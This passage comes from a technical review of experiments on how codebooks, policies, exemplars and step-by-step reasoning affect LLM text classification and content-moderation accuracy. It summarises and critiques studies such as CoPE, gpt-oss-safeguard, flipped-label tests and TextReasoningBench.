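The models needed little help to tell cooperation from conflict. The finer categories depend on conventions about whether an action has happened yet. For example, an activist's hunger strike is labelled "threaten" when he announces it, "protest" when he carries it out, and "yield" when he ends it after negotiations. A high score without the codebook leaves less room for improvement, but the last column shows that the codebook also closed a larger share of the gap for the finer labels.

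Even a complete guideline can't supply conventions that its writers never wrote down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) lists three reasons why a model's label may differ from the reference label. The first, that the model failed to apply a clear rule, is the only one that is a failure to follow instructions. The other two are that the codebook doesn't settle the case and that the reference label is itself ambiguous or inconsistent with the codebook.

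### Political-science codebooks

In an earlier study, *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) collected three codebooks with thousands of hand-labelled texts on political violence in Pakistan, protests in the United States, and the policies in party manifestos. They gave each codebook to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small models that are now dated. Weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each category in proportion to its frequency, was between 53 and 65 on the first two codebooks but only 15 to 19 on the manifesto codebook, which had 142 categories.

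Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used the same three collections, with the manifesto categories reduced to 49, and compared prompts containing the codebook with prompts that only named the labels. These are their weighted F1 scores:

| Codebook | Mistral-7B: names → codebook | Llama-3.3-70B: names → codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Violence in Pakistan | 44.9 → 54.8 | 59.1 → 70.4 |
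| Party manifestos | 39.4 → 40.4 | 44.3 → 48.5 |
| US protests | 66.5 → 65.8 | 66.4 → 65.2 |

The codebook helped most with classifying violence in Pakistan, where some distinctions between labels are conventions. For example, a violent clash between two groups of civilians counts as a riot, but a clash between students and police counts as a violent political demonstration. Labels in the protest codebook, such as "rally" and "march", are easier to understand on their own. For manifestos, the codebook prompts usually listed only the 30 categories closest to the text, so some of the gain may come from having fewer options.

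The larger model gained more from the two codebooks that helped. That counts against the idea that stronger models no longer need guidelines, but the two models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference.

The format of a codebook can matter as much as its presence. Halterman and Keith reorganised each codebook so that every category had a short definition, clarifications and, where available, positive and negative examples. On US protests, this raised Mistral-7B's score from 51 with the original codebook to 65. Mishra and colleagues gave the same model only label names, and it also scored 65 on the same development texts. The original codebook may therefore have made the model considerably worse, although the two studies' prompts also differed in other ways. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) also found that codebooks revised by language models, with expert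 input on selected points, produced better labels than one that experts had refined over months.

### Whether models follow the codebook or the label's name

A model can give the right label without using the codebook, by relying on the meanings of words like "protest" or "riot" that it learned in training. Halterman and Keith tested for this by adding an exception to the codebook saying that a category doesn't apply if the text discusses an elephant. They also added a sentence about elephants to the texts. A model that follows the codebook should change its answer only when both the exception and the elephant are present. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did poorly on this test. Their scores fell when the researchers replaced the label names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1" or swapped the names between definitions.

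Mistral-7B assigned a manifesto sentence about education funding to the welfare category, even though the codebook excludes education from that category. It also labelled a demonstration a "rally", apparently because that word appeared in the first sentence.

Mishra and colleagues studied swapped names in more detail, trying ten rearrangements of the label names on 1,000 texts from each collection. For example, if the definition of an assassination appears under the name "riot", a model that follows the codebook should label a political killing "riot". Mistral-7B followed the rearranged codebook in 11% of cases on US protests, 13% on Pakistan and 3% on manifestos. It gave the original label in 56%, 21% and 30% of cases, respectively. Most of its other answers were labels that matched neither version.

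Fine-tuning on labelled examples raises ordinary scores a great deal. Halterman and Keith used it to raise Mistral-7B's score on the Pakistan data from 53 to 82. But when Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each collection and repeated the swap, the models gave the original label more often in all six cases, by 5 to 29 percentage points. They followed the rearranged definitions reliably more often in only one case, by 2 points, so the training had mostly strengthened the existing link between texts and labels.

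Swapping names is an extreme test, however, because a careful person who found the definition of assassination under "riot" might assume a printing error. Mishra and colleagues note that the test shows whether a model adopts a new pairing of names and definitions, not whether it follows a changed boundary between categories. A model could fail the test and still correctly exclude labour strikes from "protest" when told to.

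### Models trained to apply a supplied policy

Several developers have trained models to read a policy and apply it, so that a platform can change its rules without retraining a classifier. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, did this with Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They wrote policies on seven topics, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales. Each policy contains a definition, lists of violations and exceptions, and borderline examples. The policies on each topic range from very permissive to very strict, so the same post appears in the training data with different labels under different policies. If a post violates three of five policies, a model that ignores the policy can be right at most three times out of five.

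The developers tested CoPE on posts and policy versions held out from training. The table shows F1 scores for three of the models they compared.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, internal | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Hate speech, public Ethos dataset | 84 | 84 | 74 |
| Toxic speech, internal | 90 | 75 | 49 |
| Self-harm, internal | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment, internal | 73 | 30 | 50 |

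CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o, a much larger model that is now old. But CoPE has an advantage on the internal tests, because their policies and labels come from the same process as its training data. On Ethos, an outside dataset, its lead over GPT-4o disappeared.

Every model in the comparison either received a policy or, in the case of some specialised moderation models, had its own categories built in. The developers didn't test CoPE without a policy or report results for Gemma 2 before the training, so the scores don't show how much either the policy or the training contributed. Paschalides and colleagues did compare CoPE with and without a definition, and supplying one lowered its score by about two points on each of their four datasets.

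OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of reasoning models with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Each model takes a policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A traditional moderation classifier instead infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI had earlier built a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model for agreeing with human experts' judgments.

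OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the new models with the gpt-oss models they were made from. In the main test, each prompt contained several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy.

| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
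| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

The accuracies in the first column are low partly because a model has to get every policy right for its answer to count as correct. With five policies and independent errors, a model that is right 86% of the time on each would get all five right 47% of the time. Each safeguard model has an untuned counterpart of the same size, so the experiment isolates the effect of the extra training, which was 11 to 14 points on the main test and 2 to 4 on the others. Model size made little difference. Because every model received a policy or a prompt adapted from one, the results don't show how much the policy helped. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples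 can still outperform these models.

Later evaluations often have the same limitation. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares one moderation model, which receives no policy when it classifies a text, with six others that receive a 14-category policy. Any difference in their scores combines the effect of the policy with the effects of different training.

*LPG* (2026) tests the effect of policies more directly by removing them from the prompts of Qwen3-4B, its reasoning version, and DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised in applying policies. Without any policy, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points and the models labelled almost everything safe. In a second test, the researchers removed only the rules that each violating text broke, so "safe" became the correct answer. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, its reasoning version in 82%, and DynaGuard in only 36%.

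This contrasts with Luz de Araujo and Roth's experiment, where removing the applicable rule barely changed the results. The results may differ because a platform's ban on a topic can be the only reason a text counts as a violation, whereas a model can handle typos without a rule about them. DynaGuard's result suggests that it had partly learned what policies usually forbid and kept applying this after the rule was removed. If so, training a model to apply policies doesn't guarantee that it uses the one in the prompt.

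### Separating the parts of a guideline

These experiments mostly compare a whole guideline with none, so they can't show which part of it helped. A guideline adds definitions, rules and exemplars at once and makes the prompt much longer. The NCBI guideline, for instance, contains both a rule to mark the shortest phrase that names a disease and a sample sentence with the correct marks. The Pakistan codebook takes up about 2,100 tokens in a prompt for Llama-3, and the manifesto codebook about 5,100.

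He and colleagues came a little closer by testing an intermediate version. For the 15 categories, adding short definitions and grouping the labels raised macro-F1 from 45.7 to 57.4. Adding worked examples, notes on the timing of events, and rules for commonly confused categories then raised it to 63.3. The researchers attribute this second gain to the whole package because they added these elements together.

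Only Halterman and Keith removed individual components, and only for Mistral-7B on the Pakistan codebook. Removing clarifications and examples generally lowered the score. But when only names and one-sentence definitions were left in the prompt, removing the definitions raised it. The definitions seem to have helped that model only in combination with the rest of the codebook, if at all.

Small changes to a long document can also have effects unrelated to their content. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in their full codebook but left the definitions unchanged, 21.2% of the predictions on a subset of 312 texts changed. Removing an example from a codebook moves every entry after it, so a change in the score may come from the new positions rather than the missing example.

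## Experiments that vary the exemplars

The exemplars in a codebook may help because they show where a category ends, or only because they show what an answer looks like. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tried to separate such effects in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They changed the exemplars to remove each of the four kinds of information that exemplars can convey, one at a time, while keeping as much of the rest as possible.

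| What exemplars convey | How to remove it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The link between texts and labels | Give each text a random label from the set | Loss of 0 to 5 points |
| The kind of text to expect | Replace the texts with random sentences from another source | Further loss of 3 to 16 points for most models |
| The set of labels | Use random English words as labels | Further loss of 5 to 16 points with the usual way of choosing a label |
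| The format, a text followed by a label | Leave out all the labels or all the texts | Score close to, or below, the score without exemplars |

Min and colleagues tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. The 26 datasets covered tasks such as sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and hate speech detection, and a prompt usually had 16 exemplars. In classification tasks, giving the exemplars random labels instead of correct ones lowered performance by only 2.6 points on average. Min and colleagues conclude that models mostly learn how texts relate to labels during training, and that exemplars help them identify which task to perform.

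This result supports only a limited conclusion, because a random label in a two-label task is right half the time. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification, although it still did better than without exemplars. Several models also scored barely above chance on many of the datasets, so bad labels could hardly lower their scores. The averages also hide some large effects. On a financial sentiment dataset, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points.

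### Flipped labels and model size

In a harsher test, researchers give every exemplar the opposite label, so that favourable reviews are labelled "negative", but still score the model's answers against the true labels. Accuracy stays the same if the model ignores the exemplars' labels and falls far below 50% if it follows them.

Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test with 16 exemplars per label on datasets that included SST-2, QQP and Ethos. The accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while that of the older GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%. The results for Google's PaLM are better evidence of the effect of size, because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters share their training data and procedure. The smaller versions barely changed their answers, but accuracy fell to as low as 31% in the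 larger ones.

In a second test, the labels were "foo" and "bar", so a model could learn their meaning only from the exemplars. This change reduced accuracy much less in larger models than in small ones. On Ethos, PaLM's performance rose sharply between 8 and 62 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues conclude that large models learn more from the link between texts and labels, whereas small ones rely on what they had already learned about the label words.

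Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar", but its accuracy never fell below 50% when the labels were flipped. Instruction tuning seems to make a model better at learning new labels but also more likely to keep using familiar ones in their usual sense.

If larger models rely more on the labels, mislabelled exemplars should lower their accuracy more. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical reason. In its analysis, small models rely mainly on the most important features of the input, while large ones cover more features and are therefore more easily affected by noise.

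Later tests have made the role of model size less clear. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they can't learn flipped labels at all. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

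The accuracies in the paper's appendix support a different conclusion, that models need not be very large to follow flipped labels. With eight flipped exemplars, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the original label for only 37.4% of texts in SST-2 and 34.6% in Ethos, so it followed the flipped labels on most texts. Its instruction-tuned version scored 47.4% and 53.7%, which fits the earlier finding about Flan-PaLM. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with about 1.2 billion parameters learned flipped labels.

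### Correct exemplars in three sizes of Gemma

Krishna Kumar also tested correct exemplars on sentiment, paraphrase and hate speech within one model family, Google's Gemma 3. Each cell gives accuracy without exemplars, with eight correct ones, and with eight flipped ones. MRPC is a second paraphrase dataset.

| Dataset | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 48.9 / 84.2 / 66.9 | 94.1 / 90.7 / 81.6 | 89.6 / 93.1 / 63.0 |
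| QQP (paraphrase) | 24.7 / 65.6 / 55.3 | 65.2 / 80.0 / 74.7 | 85.0 / 81.4 / 62.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 63.9 / 65.7 / 49.5 | 72.4 / 72.5 / 59.3 | 83.6 / 78.0 / 72.2 |
| Ethos (hate speech) | 30.2 / 73.0 / 35.9 | 59.9 / 69.1 / 57.3 | 62.8 / 75.1 / 43.1 |

On both paraphrase datasets, the gain from correct exemplars shrinks as the model grows and becomes a loss at 12 billion parameters. On hate speech, correct exemplars help all three models. On sentiment, the smallest model gains a lot, the middle one loses a little, and the largest gains a little.

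A model's accuracy without exemplars explains these results better than its size does. Correct exemplars helped or made no difference whenever a model started below 75%, but they lowered accuracy in three of the four cases where it started above 80%. The 12-billion-parameter model still had room to improve on the Ethos dataset, perhaps because what counts as hate speech depends so much on the annotators' convention.

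However, some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. An accuracy of 24.7% on a two-label task is far worse than guessing, and the standard deviation between runs was 15 points. Either the bare prompt misled the smallest model or the program that read its answers often assigned the wrong label. Krishna Kumar excluded answers that matched no label, so a fall in unusable answers can't directly explain the gain.

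The flipped exemplars help show how much of a gain depends on correct labels. Without exemplars, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.6% on QQP. Correct exemplars raised this to 78.4%, and flipped ones raised it to 71.6%, so more than 80% of the gain didn't depend on correct labels. The exemplars may have corrected the model's strong tendency to give one of the two answers. The importance of correct labels can vary greatly between tasks, since flipped labels cut the same model's accuracy on SST-2 from 90.4% to 47.4%.

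Krishna Kumar tested no reasoning models, so these accuracies don't show whether a model that works through a case before answering would detect the exemplars' wrong labels or follow them more consistently.

### Exemplars that leave out a label

Random labels do little damage partly because the exemplars still show every possible answer. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave all eight exemplars the same label and tested six models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, on cases where the other label was correct. When the task was to tell descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats, no model got more than 12% of these cases right, compared with 51% to 86% when the exemplars had both labels. On sentiment classification, the gap was 84 to 100 percentage points for the three models tested.

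These figures cover only the cases whose label was missing from the exemplars. A model that always repeats the label it has seen would get the remaining cases right, so it would score about 50% on a balanced test.

Adding a single exemplar with the missing label prevented the collapse, raising accuracy from 0% to 100%, when it came last before the test case, but had no effect when it came first.

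In a task with four labels, Liu also found that leaving "dog" out of the exemplars lowered the probability the models assigned to it by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4, compared with exemplars that covered all the labels equally. This supports the suspicion about Luz de Araujo and Roth's sentiment prompts, whose exemplars never showed "neutral" although the test suite required it.

The tasks had only ten test items per label, and most of the models were of a kind that people rarely use directly. The normal chat format reduced the gap to 18 points in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. Another instruction-tuned model behaved differently in chat format, so it is uncertain how far the effect applies to ordinary use.

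### Exemplars that fit two different rules

Exemplars can leave the task unclear even when they are correct and cover every label. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which favourable film reviews are labelled 1 and unfavourable restaurant reviews 0, so the labels could stand for sentiment or topic. The model's label for a favourable restaurant review shows which rule it has inferred, because the correct label would be 1 for sentiment and 0 for topic.

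GPT-3 classified by sentiment with a probability of 92.4%. With the instruction "Classify based on the topic" added to the prompt, it classified by topic with a probability of 98.9%. Replacing the labels 1 and 0 with "movie" and "food" worked equally well.

The full experiment gave less encouraging results. Si and colleagues used 16 ambiguous exemplars per prompt and 1,200 test texts to which the two rules gave different labels. The tasks were sentiment, toxicity, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how often two versions of GPT-3 followed the less usual rule, such as one about topic or length, when the prompt was meant to encourage it. A score of 50 means no preference between the rules.

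| Addition to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words that name the feature | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| A short explanation with each exemplar | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Clarifying exemplars in place of half the ambiguous ones | 65.5 | 51.6 |

None of the additions reliably determined which rule the models followed. The one-sentence instruction helped only text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned version, and it helped that model slightly more than eight clarifying exemplars did. Explanations worked best for that model, but even with them it followed the intended rule only 64% of the time.

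The effect also depended on the rule. When the intended rule was to distinguish government texts from fiction, an instruction raised the rate at which text-davinci-002 followed the rule from 28.7% to 70.7%. For a rule about overlapping words, an instruction lowered that rate from 39.2% to 35.4%. The model kept to its preferred rule of classifying by sentiment even when instructions or clarifying exemplars pointed to punctuation.

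These models are long obsolete, and they differ in training data as well as instruction tuning, so the comparison can't show the effect of size. The design is still useful because an ordinary test set contains few texts that two plausible rules would label differently, so a model can score well even if it has inferred the wrong rule.

### News topics and court cases

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested twelve open models with and without exemplars on two Ukrainian tasks. The models assigned 204 news texts to one of seven topics and predicted which of seven outcomes each of 196 court cases had, given only the facts. Two models gave invalid output, leaving ten with usable results. The table gives accuracy without and with exemplars.

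| Model | News topics | Court cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8 → 73.0 (+37.3) | 24.0 → 33.7 (+9.7) |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.0 → 75.0 (+35.0) | 37.8 → 37.2 (−0.5) |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.8 → 72.5 (+14.7) | 38.8 → 40.3 (+1.5) |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9 → 54.4 (+47.5) | 29.6 → 34.7 (+5.1) |
| Falcon3 7B | 28.9 → 58.3 (+29.4) | 20.4 → 30.1 (+9.7) |
| Granite 8B | 33.3 → 56.9 (+23.5) | 30.1 → 33.2 (+3.1) |
| Nemotron 8B | 51.0 → 77.0 (+26.0) | 32.1 → 33.2 (+1.0) |
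| Mistral Nemo 12B | 32.4 → 58.3 (+26.0) | 33.2 → 34.2 (+1.0) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9 → 59.3 (+2.5) | 36.7 → 41.3 (+4.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3 → 55.9 (−2.5) | 35.7 → 34.7 (−1.0) |

Ovcharov checked the differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the texts that a model classifies correctly with one prompt and incorrectly with the other. If exemplars made no difference, about as many wrong predictions should become right as right ones become wrong. Nine of the ten models gained on news, and eight of those gains were significant. On court cases, only the gains of Falcon3 and Qwen3 8B were significant.

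Llama's loss on news, a net change of five texts, was not significant. Even if the exemplars had made five correct predictions wrong and corrected none, the exact version of the test would give p = 0.06. Llama's result is therefore weak evidence that exemplars harm large models.

Within the Qwen3 family, the gain on news falls as size increases, but the scores with exemplars are close, at 73.0, 75.0 and 72.5. The larger models gained less because they already did better without exemplars. All three scores may be at the limit of what the models can do on this task, or at a limit set by inconsistent labels. On court cases, the gain doesn't fall steadily, since the 14-billion-parameter model does slightly worse than the 32-billion one.

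### How much of the gain is format repair?

Without exemplars, Mistral 7B scored 6.9% on news, well below the roughly 14% expected from random guessing among seven topics, probably because it gave answers that didn't match any label. It scored 29.6% without exemplars on court cases, which also have seven labels, so the problem seems specific to the news prompt.

Exemplars would fix such a problem without improving the model's ability to recognise topics. If a model recognises topics equally well under both prompts and loses points only when its answer matches no label, the usable share of answers without exemplars would be 6.9 / 54.4, or about 13%, for Mistral and 49% for Qwen3 8B. These figures describe the extreme case in which format explains the entire gain. Ovcharov doesn't report the share of invalid answers, which would show how close they are to the true values. Restricting the output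 to the seven labels under both prompts would separate the effect of fixing the format from any improvement in classification.

### The random-text control

Ovcharov mainly asked why exemplars help some models and not others. Exemplars made the prompts five to eight times longer, and length alone can change a model's internal representation of the text. This makes it harder to test the common idea that exemplars do harm by distorting that representation, in which case larger changes should do more harm.

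To separate length from content, Ovcharov ran each text through a model three times: with the bare prompt, with exemplars, and with random text of the same length in place of the exemplars. Each time, he recorded the hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes internally, at the point where it is about to give the label. The shift between two hidden states is one minus their cosine similarity, so identical directions give a shift of 0. Subtracting the shift caused by random text leaves the part that Ovcharov attributes to content:

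content shift = shift with exemplars − shift with random text

For Llama 3.3 70B, random text produced 0.252 of the total shift of 0.319 (79%), leaving 0.067. For Granite 8B, it produced only 0.087 of 0.610 (14%), leaving 0.523. The paper's abstract gives the share due to length as 40% to 79%, but in its results the share ranges from about 11% to 79% and exceeds half in only two of the twelve models.

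The gain from exemplars on news was only weakly correlated with the total shift (0.20), but more strongly with the content shift (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.043). Ovcharov concludes that models benefit more when the content of the exemplars changes their representations more. This conclusion is based on ten models, and the correlation with the content shift falls to 0.50 without Granite. On court cases, that correlation was 0.59 and not significant.

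The correlation could also arise because the content shift partly measures how exemplars correct the format of answers. In a weaker model, exemplars may turn the start of an unusable answer into the start of a label, which would change the hidden state at that exact point. The three models with the smallest content shifts, Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 32B, had the three highest news scores without exemplars. They had less to gain, and they may already have been about to give a valid label.

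Ovcharov measured hidden states but not accuracy in the random-text control, so the experiment doesn't show whether a longer prompt alone makes models classify worse, though this would be easy to test. Random text differs from exemplars in grammar and vocabulary as well as meaning, and he suggests shuffled or wrongly labelled exemplars as finer controls.

### Masking the exemplars in one model

Ovcharov then tested whether the exemplars caused the drop in Llama's score. In a language model, attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. He kept the exemplars in the prompt but zeroed every weight linking them to the final token, where the model produces its answer. Accuracy on news rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the 58.3% without exemplars.

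Ovcharov takes this as causal evidence that the exemplars hurt the model's performance and that the extra length helps it. The differences are small (seven texts for the first claim and two for the second), and he reports no significance test for either. The masking may also be incomplete. It stops the final token from attending to the exemplars directly, but the tokens of the news text can still attend to them and pass information to the final token.

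Ovcharov ran this test only on Llama, compressed to 4 bits per parameter to save memory, and notes that the compression could have caused the harm. The result also provides no evidence about reasoning models, because he had switched off Qwen3's thinking mode and the one dedicated reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 14B, gave invalid output.

### Losses on court decisions

An earlier study by the same author, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (Ovcharov, 2026), found much larger losses in models that started with high scores. Seven models read 273 court decisions and had to identify the type and outcome of each case and extract the laws cited. This time they saw the full decision, including the ruling, so they could read the outcome rather than having to predict it.

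Three exemplars lowered the score in 12 of the 21 combinations of model and task. Four of those losses were half a point or less and concerned the extraction of laws, which leaves eight losses in 14 classification tests. The largest were on case outcomes:

| Model | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 93.8 | 67.8 |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 96.0 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7 | 81.0 |
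| Mistral Large 3 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| Nova Pro | 92.3 | 92.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.2 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 86.8 | 89.7 |

In this experiment the exemplars had few formatting errors to correct, and the model that did worst without them gained the most. The losses are severe, since 84% of the decisions had the outcome "granted" and a model that always gave that answer would have beaten three of the seven models. Of the two Qwen3 models, one improved and the other got worse, but they differ in architecture as well as size, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone.

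The earlier exemplars mostly showed rare outcomes, which might have made models predict those outcomes too often. Ovcharov therefore tried five exemplars in roughly natural proportions, four "granted" and one "denied". Qwen3 235B still scored only 67.4% and Nemotron 80.2%. The new exemplars left out two outcomes, but these make up only 10% of the decisions, so the missing labels can't account for Qwen's 26-point loss.

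Ovcharov suggests that the many word forms of Ukrainian interfere with learning from exemplars. The news results count against this as a general explanation, because exemplars in Ukrainian raised accuracy on that task by 24 points on average. He also didn't run the legal task in another language. The wording of the prompt matters too, because Qwen3 235B's score with exemplars is 67.8% in one table and 49.1% in another, and English instructions raised the lower score to 60.1%. All three scores are far below the 93.8% without exemplars, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

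### Gains from hundreds of exemplars

A handful of exemplars may be too few to teach a model an unfamiliar convention. *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested Flan-T5-Large on datasets that had been part of its training and on others that had not. On SST-2, a set of film reviews included in that training, exemplars raised the score only from 94.7 to 95.2. On Measuring Hate Speech, which was new to the model, exemplars raised the score from 37.1 to 40.1, while fine-tuning on a small set of labelled texts raised it to 58.0. The labelled texts evidently taught the model much that the exemplars had not. On SST-5, a version of the film reviews with five levels of sentiment, exemplars lowered the score from 42.0 to 37.6.

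Newer models accept prompts long enough for hundreds of exemplars. In *Team Unibuc* (2025), Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu used such prompts to identify the emotions that most readers would attribute to a writer. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached a macro-F1 of 0.69 with six exemplars, 0.76 with 500 and 0.77 with 600. The English validation set apparently had only 116 texts, so the gain from 500 to 600 means little, but the overall gain is substantial. Min and colleagues had found little improvement beyond eight exemplars in much older models.

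Marchitan and colleagues often found the models' answers more convincing than the emotion labels when the two disagreed. Hundreds of exemplars may therefore have taught Gemini how these particular annotators judged emotions. Repeating the test with random labels would show whether the gain depends on the labels or comes from seeing more texts of the same kind.

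## Experiments that ask for or supply reasons

A rationale states the reason for a label, which the model would otherwise have to infer from an exemplar. Researchers either ask the model to write a rationale before it answers or supply rationales that someone else has written. Luz de Araujo and Roth asked for reasons only alongside a long list of rules and under a tight length limit, so the performance losses they measured are weak evidence about written reasoning in general.

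### Step-by-step answers from nine models

The broadest test of written reasons in classification is *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026). It compares seven ways of prompting nine models on five datasets: SST-2, tweets labelled for irony, tweets labelled for sarcasm, news topics, and TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they need, such as a person or a place. The direct prompt asks for exactly one label, and the step-by-step prompt adds "Let's think step by step". Neither contains exemplars or definitions. *TextReasoningBench* averages five runs of each configuration, using random sampling.

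The table gives macro-F1 for direct and step-by-step answers. The first four models are the ones that Guo and colleagues class as small.

| Model | Film reviews (SST-2) | Irony | Sarcasm | Question type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.8 → 93.3 | 66.7 → 65.9 | 51.7 → 52.0 | 85.4 → 84.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91.0 → 91.1 | 40.4 → 60.1 | 28.6 → 47.3 | 67.4 → 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.2 → 90.9 | 70.2 → 62.0 | 62.1 → 52.2 | 82.9 → 71.5 |
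| Qwen3-8B | 92.9 → 90.6 | 44.0 → 66.1 | 32.0 → 53.0 | 81.8 → 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.0 → 94.1 | 71.5 → 76.4 | 53.7 → 60.6 | 83.6 → 86.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 85.9 → 86.0 | 75.0 → 75.3 | 92.6 → 92.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.4 → 94.3 | 79.3 → 74.8 | 67.0 → 64.9 | 85.8 → 86.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 94.7 → 93.7 | 71.6 → 70.8 | 56.4 → 57.2 | 88.2 → 88.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 94.8 → 94.6 | 79.0 → 77.1 | 61.9 → 62.5 | 88.4 → 89.5 |

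On film reviews, reasoning changed the score by about a point or less for every model except Qwen3-8B, which lost 2.3. On irony, the changes were much larger but did not follow model size. Two of the four small models gained about 20 points and the other two lost points. Among the large models, DeepSeek gained 5.0 points, GPT-5.2 stayed the same and the other three lost between 0.8 and 4.6.

The two biggest gains on irony came from Gemma and Qwen3-8B, which had done worse than guessing when they answered directly. Their direct accuracies were 46.7% and 49.1% on irony, a task with two labels, and 28.6% and 32.1% on sarcasm. They probably gave one label far too often, and did so less when they wrote something before answering. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports a similar failure on Arabic memes. Without step-by-step reasoning,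 a Llama model put about 95% of the test items in a single class and got 7% right. Most of the models in that study did worse without reasoning, but GPT-4.1 did slightly better without it on the Arabic set.

Results for small and large models differ fairly cleanly only on question type. All four small models did worse, by up to 11 points, and four of the five large ones did better, by up to 3. Some of the errors look like disagreements about labelling convention. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a model correctly labelled "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" as "human" but switched to "description" after reasoning, which is a sensible answer given that nobody had defined the label.

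Guo and colleagues conclude that simple reasoning gives large models consistent gains, typically of 1% to 3%, but their scores support a weaker claim. Averaged over all five datasets, the step-by-step prompt raised the macro-F1 of the five large models by 0.5 points. Without DeepSeek, it lowered the average by 0.3 points. The large models' scores did move less than those of the smaller models, in either direction.

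The comparison may also understate the effect for any model that already reasons under the direct prompt. The published efficiency scores imply that Gemini used about 375 tokens per film review with the direct prompt and 523 with the step-by-step one, while Kimi used 10 and 153. The counts don't look comparable across models, since they are supposed to include the prompt, which wouldn't fit in ten tokens, but Gemini may well have been reasoning in both conditions. Conversely, a setting or an instruction to reason doesn't prove that a model did so. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports that when GPT-5 was asked, with its reasoning mode on, whether a short comment was toxic, its response contained no reasoning.

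### Reasons combined with exemplars

Guo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with four exemplars in the prompt. They therefore tested prompts that ask for reasons but give no rules, both with and without exemplars, a comparison that Luz de Araujo and Roth's design lacks.

| Model and task | Direct | Exemplars only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, film reviews | 92.9 | 93.8 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
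| Qwen3-8B, irony | 44.0 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, question type | 81.8 | 78.3 | 76.0 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.2, film reviews | 95.3 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.2, irony | 85.9 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5.2, question type | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.3 | 93.4 |

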